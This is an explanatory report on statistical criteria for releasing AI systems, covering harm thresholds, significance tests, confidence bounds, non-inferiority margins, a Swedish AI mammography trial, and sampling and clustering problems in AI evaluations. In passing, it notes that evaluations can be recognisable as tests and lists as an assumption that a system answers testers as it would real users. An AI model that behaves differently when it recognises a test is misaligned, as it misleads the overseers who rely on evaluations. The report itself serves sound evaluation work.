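# Hypothesis tests, estimates with tolerances and decision theory as criteria for deploying AI systems

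## What a deployment criterion has to settle

A deployment criterion is a rule for judging whether an AI system's test results are good enough to release it. The decision is based on a limited set of tests but affects a far larger number of uses that nobody has observed yet. Some criteria concern how often a system causes harm. Others concern whether it has reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Either kind can be based on statistical methods such as significance tests, estimates with a stated tolerance, confidence bounds, and rules that weigh the consequences of errors. The textbook versions of these methods mostly assume that the test cases are a random sample of the uses that matter, which is often untrue for AI systems.

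Developers' policies usually include steps between releasing a system and withholding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists several examples. Meta's policy permits release with safeguards at moderate risk, rules out release at high risk and stops development at critical risk. The South Korean company Naver deploys low-risk systems and monitors them afterwards. If it has identified a risk, it either limits the system to authorised users or withholds it until it has added safeguards.

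Further testing is also an action, and a criterion should say when to choose it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes rejecting an agent's proposed change to itself from an inconclusive result, in which the data neither meet the requirement nor establish a material failure. A cautious developer keeps the old version in both cases, but only rejection is evidence that the new one is worse. The paper permits more sampling only if testers planned it in advance or use a statistical method that remains valid when they look at the data repeatedly. Otherwise, testers could continue until a lucky run of cases let the system pass.

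Suppose a company wants to release a chat assistant and will accept dangerous medical advice in at most 1 of 1,000 conversations. Its testers run 5,000 conversations and find dangerous advice in 2 of them. Before the company can act on that count, it needs a definition of the harm, a target population, a threshold and a rule for dealing with uncertainty.

### Harm, target population and threshold

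The harm rate, the share of uses in which the system causes the defined harm, depends on what "dangerous advice" means. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, a study of answers about a common vaginal infection, classed an answer as unsafe if any statement in it could plausibly contribute to physical harm, delayed care or misuse of medication. It did not automatically count minor omissions that were unlikely to change what a patient does.

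Whether a system meets a deployment threshold can depend on how harm is defined. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined an assistant for clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, and that 37 of these (2.5% of all responses) raised major safety concerns. In 25 of the 115 cases (about 1.7% of all responses), the clinician appeared to have adopted the harmful advice in full. With a threshold of 2%, the system would fail if every potentially harmful recommendation counted as harm, but pass if only those the clinician fully adopted did.

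The target population is all the uses the company needs to know about when deciding whether to deploy. For the chat assistant, it might be every conversation, or only those about health. If one conversation in twenty concerns health, a rate of 1 in 1,000 over all conversations is a rate of 1 in 50 among those about health. The company has to choose this population before testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise tells evaluators to specify what they are measuring, and for what purpose, before they develop or run an evaluation.

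A threshold is the harm rate or capability level beyond which the developer may not deploy the system, or may deploy it only with added safeguards. Tests cannot determine what the threshold should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) therefore splits certification into two stages. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies, and engineers then estimate whether the system complies. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They also cite aviation, which limits safety-critical functions such as flight control to one failure per billion hours. They concede that if the authority chooses the range of inputs badly, the certificate will show compliance with the wrong standard.

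Even a low rate of dangerous advice can affect many people if an assistant has many users. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week using ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. If an assistant had 230 million users who each held one conversation a week, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 230,000 conversations with dangerous advice every week. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much good the other conversations do and where people would otherwise turn, and 5,000 test conversations provide no information about either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, whereas aviation and nuclear power use them.

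### What 2 cases in 5,000 can show

The chat assistant's observed harm rate is 2 in 5,000, or 0.4 in 1,000, which is less than half the threshold. The true rate may be different, even if the testers drew their conversations at random and independently from the target population, because the count would vary by chance from one set of 5,000 to the next. This variation is called sampling error. With such sampling and a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, testers would find five cases on average, but they would find two or fewer in about one test out of eight.

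A significance test turns this reasoning into a rule. It starts from a null hypothesis, the claim the tester keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The company might take as its null hypothesis that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or more (choosing the opposite claim would have different consequences). The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption were true. Here it is about 0.125, the one-in-eight chance just mentioned. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than a cut-off fixed in advance, conventionally 0.05, so two cases in 5,000 are not enough to reject it.

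Such a test can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means concluding that an overly harmful assistant is acceptable. A Type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, which here means failing to recognise that an assistant meets the standard. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. In the example, only a count of 0 or 1 leads to rejection, so if the true rate were 0.4 in 1,000, well under the limit, the power would be about 41% and the test would fail to clear the assistant more often than not.

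A confidence interval gives a range of harm rates instead of a verdict on one claim. *Estimation vs. testing*, a set of course notes, describes it as the set of all values that a test would not reject. For 2 cases in 5,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 1.4 in 1,000. The 95% is the interval's coverage, the share of repetitions in which an interval computed this way contains the true value. A company that worries only about rates that are too high can compute a one-sided confidence bound, a limit meant to lie above the true rate in 95% of repetitions. In the example, this bound is about 1.26 in 1,000, slightly above the threshold.

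None of these figures is the probability that the assistant is too harmful. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that a p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the hypothesis is true. A large p-value also does not show that the null hypothesis is correct, since other hypotheses may fit the same data better. Training gives limited protection against these mistakes. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found persistent misreadings in all groups. A board that hears "p = 0.125" could easily mistake it for a 12.5% risk of releasing a dangerous product.

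### The bare comparison

A company could check only whether the observed rate is below the threshold. Since 0.0004 is less than 0.001, the assistant would pass. This is the point-estimate criterion, and it is the weakest one in use because it has no rule for uncertainty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In the example, an organisation has set a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new system. Testing and field data yield an estimated risk score of 0.18, which is below the threshold, so the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment.

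The scenario does not give the number of cases behind the score. If 0.18 were a failure rate, it could come from 9 failures in 50 cases, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.31, or from 900 failures in 5,000, with an interval from about 0.17 to 0.19. Only the larger test would establish whether the system exceeds the limit, provided the sampling assumptions hold. The scenario also does not specify what harm the score measures, whether the cases resemble the intended use, or how bad a wrong decision would be.

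The short scenario shows only part of Lee and colleagues' method. In the same passage, they list confidence bounds on harm rates among the uses of statistical reasoning and warn that biased data and false assumptions of independence can distort the results. Their template for threshold decisions also calls for carrying uncertainty through to the end of the analysis. Someone who copied the scenario would miss these steps.

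A related problem in Lee and colleagues' case study is that it tests a different quantity from the one in their formula. An AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders, and in a trial on 200 synthetic cases the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8%, against 3.0% for two humans. Lee and colleagues treat the difference of −0.2 percentage points as a sign that the new arrangement is no worse. If inconsistency is a share of cases, that difference is less than half a case. They then compare the 2.8% inconsistency itself with a 5% limit that their formula applies to the difference. Both figures are under the limit, but a criterion should state clearly which quantity the limit applies to.

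If a version of the chat assistant has a true harm rate of 2 in 1,000, twice what the company allows, it still has an 82% chance of passing the bare comparison after 100 test conversations, because most tests of that size find no harmful case. The chance falls to 37% after 500 conversations and 7% after 5,000. A company that relied on this criterion alone could therefore improve a bad system's chances of passing by testing it less.

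### Too few cases and the wrong cases

More test conversations reduce sampling error, but they may still differ from the conversations the assistant will have with its users. Test-to-deployment error is the part of the gap between the rate in tests and the rate in use that more test cases of the same kind would not remove.

An experiment on medical advice found a large gap between how well language models perform alone and how well people perform when using them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios with doctors' help and gave them to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then assigned 1,298 members of the public to work through the scenarios, either with one of the models or, in the control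 group, with whatever means they would use at home. Participants using the models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group.

The researchers sampled 1,800 answers from the models working alone. If those answers are treated as independent, the sampling error is about one percentage point, while the gap between the two uses is about sixty points. More answers of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The gap arose partly because users left out necessary information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely. The models are now old, and current ones may ask better questions, so the gap may be a different size today. The participants also worked from written scenarios and were not ill themselves, so even this study does not fully reproduce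 real use.

The same thing could happen to the chat assistant. Its harm rate might be 0.4 in 1,000 on the testers' tidy questions but 1.5 in 1,000 with real users, who leave out symptoms and misread answers. If the company extended the test to 500,000 conversations and found 200 harmful ones, the 95% interval would narrow to roughly 0.35 to 0.46 in 1,000. That would look reassuring, but the interval would exclude the true rate with real users.

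Ordinary intervals can also describe different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. Intervals for the broader population are wider because they allow for the selection of questions. That population is defined by similarity to the benchmark, which may not resemble actual use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluators to demonstrate external validity, the degree to which test results carry over to real conditions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI judge that most evaluations before release cover too little, do not represent real use and are recognisable as tests. To address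 this, they take conversations from an earlier deployment and have the new model write the next response.

### Four bases for the decision

The bases under comparison differ in what they put in place of the bare comparison.

- A significance test asks whether the data would be improbable under a chosen null hypothesis. The company must decide which claim stands by default and how small a p-value it requires.
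- An estimate with a stated tolerance starts from the largest error that the decision can accept. The company states this tolerance before collecting data, and then has to show that its estimate is likely to be that close to the harm rate in use.
- A confidence bound replaces the observed rate with a more cautious figure. The company releases the assistant only if the upper bound is no higher than the threshold, which is also the rule that Levy and Perl propose.
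- A rule that weighs the costs of error begins with the consequences: how bad it is to release an assistant at each possible harm rate, and how bad it is to withhold one that would have helped people. The company then chooses the action with the best balance, and paying for another 5,000 test conversations can be one of the actions.

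## What a significance test of a harm rate shows

A significance test needs a null hypothesis. The company testing the chat assistant can presume either that the assistant is safe enough or that it is too harmful, until the data show otherwise. We assume for now that the 5,000 test conversations are a random, independent sample of the target population, though real tests of AI systems rarely meet that condition. Even under this assumption, the two null hypotheses can lead to opposite decisions.

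### Two presumptions and one set of data

Under a presumption of safety, the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at most 1 in 1,000. High counts of dangerous advice are evidence against it, so the p-value is the probability of finding 2 or more cases if the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. Testers calculate at the limit because any lower rate would make high counts less likely. The p-value is about 0.96. An assistant at the limit would almost always produce 2 or more cases, so finding 2 is not evidence that this one is unsafe. At the 5% level, the testers would reject the null hypothesis only if they found 10 or more.

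If the testers presume harm, they use the test already described, in which the null hypothesis is that the rate is at least 1 in 1,000. The p-value of about 0.12 is too high to reject that hypothesis, so they have not shown that the assistant is safe either.

Two companies can therefore analyze the same data correctly and make opposite decisions about this assistant. One will release it because its rule is to release unless a test shows the assistant to be unsafe, and the other will withhold it because it requires a test to show that the assistant is safe.

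The conflict looks less strange if a test can end without a conclusion. *Three-Decision Methods* (Rice and Krakauer, 2023) reviews an approach in which the tester concludes that the true value is above the comparison value, concludes that it is below, or makes no decision. If the testers run both tests on the assistant, they conclude that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 with 10 or more cases, conclude that it is below with 0 or 1, and make no decision with 2 to 9.

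That is a fair description of the evidence, but the company still has to release the assistant or withhold it. *On the Inevitability of Being Wrong* (1980), which Jellinek wrote while an assistant administrator at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argues that a regulator who postpones action on a chemical until better information arrives has made a decision, and it may be the wrong one. The choice of presumption determines whether the company releases an assistant with between 2 and 9 cases.

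### How often each presumption leads to a mistake

The table gives the probability that an assistant passes a test of 5,000 conversations, depending on its true harm rate.

| True harm rate | Presumption of safety (passes with 9 or fewer cases) | Presumption of harm (passes with 0 or 1 case) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.5 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 4% |
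| 2 in 1,000 | 46% | under 0.1% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 7% | under 0.1% |

If the company presumes the assistant is safe, one with twice the permitted harm rate passes 46% of the time, so the test's power against it is 54%. If the company presumes the assistant is harmful, one with twice the permitted rate almost never passes, but one with half the permitted rate passes only 29% of the time. In each case the 5% significance level limits how often one kind of mistake occurs, while the frequency of the other depends on the sample size.

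A larger test helps with both. With about 19,500 conversations, nearly four times the original number, a company that presumes harm could accept up to 12 cases of harm and would clear an assistant that causes harm at half the permitted rate about 81% of the time.

Presuming safety also gives a company that wants to release its product a reason to test little, while presuming harm gives it a reason to test more. After only 100 conversations, a company that presumes safety would need at least 2 harmful cases to reject the null hypothesis, so an assistant with twice the permitted rate would pass 98% of the time. A company that presumes harm could not clear any assistant with 100 conversations, because even an assistant right at the limit would produce no harmful cases in 90% of such tests.

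### The burden of proof

Regulators of toxic chemicals were arguing about this choice in the 1970s. In a 1978 article, the economist Talbot Page argued against presuming that chemicals are safe. Adelman quotes and examines the article in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (2004). Here a false positive means treating a harmless chemical as dangerous, and a false negative means treating a dangerous one as harmless. Page argued that for many chemicals a false negative is far worse, because the chemical's benefits are modest and the harm could be catastrophic. Yet scientists usually start from the null hypothesis that a chemical has no effect, so their tests limit false positives, and critics of the chemical have to prove harm.

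According to *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993), a review of a book by Carl Cranor, scientists guard against false positives because later research builds on whatever they accept as true. Regulators have a different purpose, and stricter protection against false positives means more false negatives. Jellinek pointed out that even an expensive test with a 5% chance of a false positive could have a 50% chance of missing a major effect. He suggested that regulators might sometimes do better with a significance level of 50%.

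Page later put numbers on the argument in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation of Chemical Hazard* (1983), using the example of a drug against nausea in pregnancy that may cause birth defects. The drug's benefits are worth $300 million, and the harm is $1 billion if it does cause the defects. Keeping such drugs off the market is then cheaper whenever the probability that they cause defects exceeds 30%. If the harm were $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 3%. Page concluded that the standard of proof should vary with the hazard, and that there is no special reason to prefer the civil courts' usual standard of "more likely than not".

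Jellinek turned Page's argument into a looser significance level. Adelman objects that the 30% in an example like Page's is a probability that the drug is harmful, whereas a significance level is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis when it is true. Converting one into the other requires information that the test does not contain. Adelman also warns that loosening the level may reduce false negatives only slightly, because their frequency also depends on other factors, such as the amount of data.

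Jellinek's proposal would greatly improve the test of the chat assistant, but a company could undo most of the improvement by testing fewer conversations. Suppose the company presumes safety but raises the significance level to 50%. In a test of 5,000 conversations, it would then reject the assistant if it found 6 or more cases, and an assistant with twice the permitted rate would pass 7% of the time instead of 46%. With 100 conversations, the same assistant would still pass 82% of the time.

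Adelman proposes changing the null hypothesis, so that the chemical counts as harmful until the data show that its toxicity is below a stated limit. The significance level then caps the probability of clearing a dangerous chemical, however small the study. This agrees with the advice of Jerzy Neyman, a founder of the theory of testing. Neyman reserved the name "Type I error" for whichever mistake is more important to avoid, and told users to choose the null hypothesis so that wrongly rejecting it would be that mistake. He added that the judgment of importance "lies outside of the theory of statistics". Adelman notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires tests of this kind from makers of generic drugs, who must show that their product is equivalent to the original.

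Page's argument depends on assumptions that may not hold for every product. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* accepts that regulators should balance the consequences of false negatives and false positives. But it holds that a cautious approach generally protects people only if false negatives are much worse than false positives, regulators are not short of resources and give up little by acting, and removing a suspected hazard does not create significant new ones.

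The last condition is doubtful for a chat assistant that answers health questions, because people who cannot use it may turn to something worse, or to nothing. However, in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group did better than the participants who used a language model, though the models were older.

The National Academies chapter also objects that Page sorted chemicals into dangerous and harmless, when most differ by degree. A small error in an exposure limit then does limited damage, because the extra harm and the saving largely offset each other. By the same reasoning, releasing an assistant with a harm rate of 1.1 in 1,000 is a much smaller mistake than releasing one with a rate of 10 in 1,000, although both exceed the threshold. The chapter allows that this objection may not apply to risks from biotechnology or climate change. It also may not apply to an AI system that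 could help someone make a biological weapon.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, goes further and rejects strong versions of the principle. If anyone who creates a risk has to prove that it is acceptable, the principle forbids both regulation and inaction, since both create risks. This is a good objection to demanding proof of zero risk. It is weaker against a presumption of harm with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, which an assistant can overcome with a finite amount of testing. Sunstein's point still applies to the testing itself, because while it goes on, people do without an assistant that may be good for them.

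For the chat assistant, the case for presuming harm seems stronger to the extent that the company runs the tests and can pay for more of them. But under this presumption, a test of 5,000 conversations would keep back 71% of assistants whose harm rate is half the permitted rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious each of the two errors is.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

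The presumption of safety also causes harm when people forget that it was only a presumption. According to the European Environment Agency, scientists call a study "negative" if it fails to find a statistically significant hazard, and readers then take it as evidence that there is no hazard. Adelman cites a comparison by the environmental scientist David Parkhurst, in which someone who quickly searches a messy garage and does not find the pliers has little reason to conclude that they are not there.

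A significance test can miss a large difference in harm rate between two versions of the chat assistant if testers sample too few conversations. Suppose they find 2 harmful cases in 5,000 conversations with the old version and 8 in 5,000 with the new one. The observed rate is four times as high, but a test of the null hypothesis that the two versions are equally harmful gives a p-value of about 0.11. The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even if the new version is several times as dangerous as the old one.

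Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If the true harm rates of the two versions were 0.40 and 0.41 in 1,000, the difference would be one harmful conversation in 100,000. With 100 million conversations for each version, testers would expect about 40,000 cases from one and 41,000 from the other, and a difference of that size has a p-value of about 0.0005. That would be good evidence that the versions differ, but not that the difference matters. At 230 million conversations a week, the difference would mean 2,300 additional harmful ones. The p-value does not show whether that is tolerable, so someone would have to decide.

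### Tests with a margin

Both problems arise because the null hypothesis of "no difference" doesn't reflect how large a difference would matter. Testers can build that into the test with a margin, the largest difference from a comparison value that they will still accept. Medical trials commonly use three designs, which work as follows for a harmful outcome and a margin of 20%.

- A superiority test asks whether the new method causes less harm than the old one. The null hypothesis is that it causes at least as much.
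- A non-inferiority test asks whether the new method is at most slightly worse. The null hypothesis is that it causes at least 20% more harm, so researchers who reject it have evidence that any increase is smaller than that.
- An equivalence test asks whether the two methods differ by less than the margin in either direction. The null hypothesis is that the new method is worse by at least the margin or better by at least the margin, and researchers have to reject both possibilities. This suits generic drugs, since a pill that delivers too much of the active substance can be as unwelcome as one that delivers too little.

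Adelman also uses the term "equivalence test" for the one-sided version, in which a chemical's toxicity has to be below a stated limit. The chat assistant's test under a presumption of harm has the same form, with zero harm as the comparison value and the threshold of 1 in 1,000 as the margin.

In all these designs, a small study makes it harder to pass, and a trivial difference does not cause a failure even in a very large study. The size of the margin is a judgment. Adelman concedes that it has no more objective basis than the 5% significance level, but considers it the more honest convention because an agency would have to set it openly as a matter of policy. The choice of comparison also matters, because if a developer compared each new version only with the previous one and allowed a 20% margin each time, the harm rate could double in four releases.

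A margin test always gives the same result as a confidence bound if both use the same method of calculation and matching levels, because a confidence interval is defined as the set of values that a test would not reject. For the chat assistant, suppose the null hypothesis is "the rate is at least r". As r increases, the probability of finding 2 or fewer cases in 5,000 falls, and it reaches 5% at a rate of about 1.26 in 1,000, which is the upper 95% bound. The test rejects every value above that bound and none below it. The threshold of 1 in 1,000 is below the bound, so the assistant fails both the test and a rule that the bound must not exceed the threshold. With 1 case instead of 2, the p-value would be 0.04 and the bound 0.95 in 1,000, so the assistant would pass both.

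Levy and Perl's rule of releasing a system only if the upper bound is no higher than the threshold is therefore a significance test with a presumption of harm. The bound is still better to report, because a board can see from a bound of 1.26 in 1,000 that the same data would pass at a threshold of 1.3 and fail at 1.2. The board can't tell from "not significant, p = 0.12" how near the assistant came to passing.

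### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how a result can pass a margin test without being significant in the ordinary sense. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this practice with a procedure in which AI helps decide how many radiologists are needed. An earlier report on the same trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), describes the procedure. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas on images with a score of 8 or more.

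The danger was that a single reader would miss cancers that a second might have caught, so the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two procedures and excluded 19 from the analysis. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, this left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group. A computer made the assignments after the images were taken, so neither the women nor the staff could steer higher-risk cases into one group.

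The margin allowed the AI procedure to produce at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. At the control group's rate, that would be about 35 more per 100,000 women. Lång and colleagues say they chose the margin by considering the number of interval cancers together with the radiologists' workload, which the AI procedure cut by 44.3% in an interim analysis. The researchers were thus prepared to accept some additional harm to save radiologists a large amount of time.

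Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI procedure met the non-inferiority criterion because the whole interval lies below 1.20, but the trial did not show that the procedure reduces interval cancers, since the interval includes 1. The published p-value of 0.41 is for the null hypothesis that the two rates are equal. A rough calculation from the published interval gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the null hypothesis that AI leads to at least 20% more interval cancers.

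Even specialists can describe such a result confusingly. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the 12% reduction "nonsignificant in the noninferiority design". The reduction was not significant, but the non-inferiority design was meant to test whether the outcome was worse by more than a set margin, and the result of that test was favourable.

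The AI procedure passed narrowly. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By the same rough calculation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. The procedure would also have failed with a margin of 15%. The narrow pass is a reason to look at the interval as well as the verdict, though it does not invalidate the result, since the researchers had fixed the margin in advance.

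The trial also had less power than its size suggests. Lång and colleagues expected that 100,000 women would give at least an 80% chance of meeting the criterion. At the rates the trial later observed, the chance would be that high only if AI reduced interval cancers by more than a fifth. If the two procedures were equally good, it would be only about one in four. The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of interval cancers, and 100,000 women yield fewer than 200. An AI developer who wants to show that a new system causes no more of a rare harm than an old one will face the same difficulty.

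The interim analysis, which covered the first 80,033 women, used a more lenient standard. Lång and colleagues required the AI procedure to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It detected 6.1, with an interval from 5.4 to 6.9, and so passed easily. But standard reading detected 5.1 per 1,000, so a procedure that found 40% fewer cancers could still have met the requirement. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the difference in detection was not significant at that stage (p = 0.052) and that the researchers presented the result as evidence that detection had not declined. Their conclusion was sound, although the p-value alone could not have supported it. The support comes from the interval for the ratio of the two detection rates, which ran from 1.0 to 1.5 and so left little room for a decline.

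Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected, was significantly higher with AI in the final analysis, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Most of this gain came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a small part from having fewer interval cancers. Finding more cancers helps if they would have become dangerous, but some might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues list such overdiagnosis among the possible side effects still to be assessed. A significant gain in sensitivity therefore cannot replace the comparison of interval cancers.

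Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups trustworthy, but the women were not a random sample of everyone whom AI-supported screening might affect. They attended four screening sites in southwest Sweden, and a single unit read all the images. The trial used one version of one AI system and one manufacturer's mammography equipment. Most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18 does not account for how the ratio might change with other equipment, less experienced readers or a later version of the software.

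## How AI tests depart from random and independent sampling

The p-value and the confidence bound for the chat assistant both come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of harmful cases in 5,000 conversations. That distribution applies only if four assumptions hold.

- Random draws: testers choose conversations at random from the target population, so each kind of conversation tends to appear in the test as often as in use.
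- Independence: at a given harm rate, the outcome of one test conversation carries no information about the outcome of another.
- Accurate scoring: testers count every harmful conversation and no harmless ones.
- Unchanged behaviour: the assistant answers a tester as it would answer a user who made the same request.

Strictly, only random draws and independence are sampling assumptions. Accurate scoring and unchanged behaviour are assumptions about measurement, and even a perfect random sample would not guarantee them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) therefore argues that a harm rate depends both on the model and on how testers choose the cases, provoke the harmful behaviour and score it, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

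### Random draws from the target population

Few test sets are drawn at random. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for any of their questions, and 7.0% used it alone. Convenience sampling, or taking whatever data are easy to get, was the only method in 12.3% and one of several in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

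Even the random samples came from a set of tasks that the researchers had defined, which may differ from what users ask. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues give the example of questions reused from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on these questions would not predict how it handles larger numbers. The review covers papers at leading academic conferences up to 2024, and companies' private tests could be better or worse.

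A test with the wrong mix of cases gives a biased harm rate, which can be too high or too low. Suppose that users leave out important symptoms in 25% of real conversations, and that the assistant gives dangerous advice in 4 per 1,000 of those conversations and 0.2 per 1,000 of the rest. Its harm rate in use is then 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1.15 per 1,000, which is above the threshold. If only 5% of the test conversations leave out symptoms, the expected rate in the test is 0.39 per 1,000, or about 2 cases in 5,000, which is what the testers found. If the testers look for failures and leave out symptoms in half of the conversations, the expected rate is 2.1 per 1,000.

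A company that knows these shares can correct the bias by weighting. Each test conversation with missing symptoms would count five times as much as before, because such conversations are five times as common in use as in the test. But the test contains only 250 of them, so the corrected estimate depends heavily on one or two harmful cases. It would be about as precise as one from 1,100 randomly drawn conversations.

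### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST addressed part of this problem in February 2026 with its publication AI 800-3, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy (accuracy on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (accuracy on all similar questions). Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model may answer the same question differently each time.

To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model can be written as follows:

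log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the AI system + easiness of the question

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to the probability of a wrong one. The statistician treats the easiness of each question as a random draw from a distribution, usually bell-shaped, and estimates its spread from the answers. The generalized accuracy is the predicted success rate averaged over this distribution instead of over the questions in the benchmark.

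NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond, where they gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model's were narrower. The mixed model's added precision depends on further assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

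The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. They answered each question more consistently on the table task than on the fallacy task, but their success varied more from question to question. On the table task, an evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain more from adding new questions than from repeating old ones.

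Neither kind of accuracy is the rate among real users. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) asked evaluators to imagine that their questions came at random from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". This assumption makes the mathematics work, but nobody drew the questions that way. If 5% of the test conversations leave out symptoms, a mixed model would estimate a harm rate of about 0.39 in 1,000 for "similar conversations". Its interval could be valid for that population even though the rate among real users is 1.15 in 1,000.

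### Independence and effective sample size

Testers rarely write 5,000 unrelated conversations, because it is easier to write one and vary it, for example by changing the patient's age or the wording. If the assistant fails on one version, it is more likely to fail on the others.

We can calculate how much this reduces precision. Suppose the test has k families of m conversations each, for a total of n = km. Each conversation scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Let v be the variance of one score and r the correlation between two scores from the same family, and assume that different families are independent.

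The variance of a family's total is the sum of its m variances and the covariances of its m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each of which is rv:

variance of a family's total = mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv[1 + (m − 1)r]

Adding up k independent families gives nv[1 + (m − 1)r]. The observed harm rate is the overall total divided by n, so its variance is this figure divided by n²:

variance of the observed rate = (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

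If the conversations were independent, the variance would be v/n, so the expression in square brackets is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent random cases that would give an equally precise estimate.

If a test has 500 families, each with 10 versions of a conversation, and the correlation within families is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 5,000 conversations then give about as much information as 1,350 independent ones, and the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 1.9 times the value from the usual formula. For a rare harm, a correlation of 0.3 means that if one version of a conversation produces dangerous advice, each other version has about a 30% chance of doing so too.

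Clustering of this kind does not bias the estimated harm rate, because the average over many repetitions of the test stays the same. But the harmful cases occur in clusters, so a test is more likely to find none and also more likely to find many. An interval calculated as if the cases were independent is too narrow.

Adding more versions of the same conversations soon adds little information. With a correlation of 0.3, a family can provide no more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent conversations. Even with 100 versions each, the 500 families would provide less information than 1,700 independent conversations. To match 5,000 independent conversations, the testers would need 1,850 families of 10.

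### How strong the correlation is in real tests

Miller brought clustered standard errors, a standard social science method for correlated data, into the evaluation of language models. The method uses the test results to estimate the effect of correlation between questions in the same group, based on whether they tend to score above or below average together. Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

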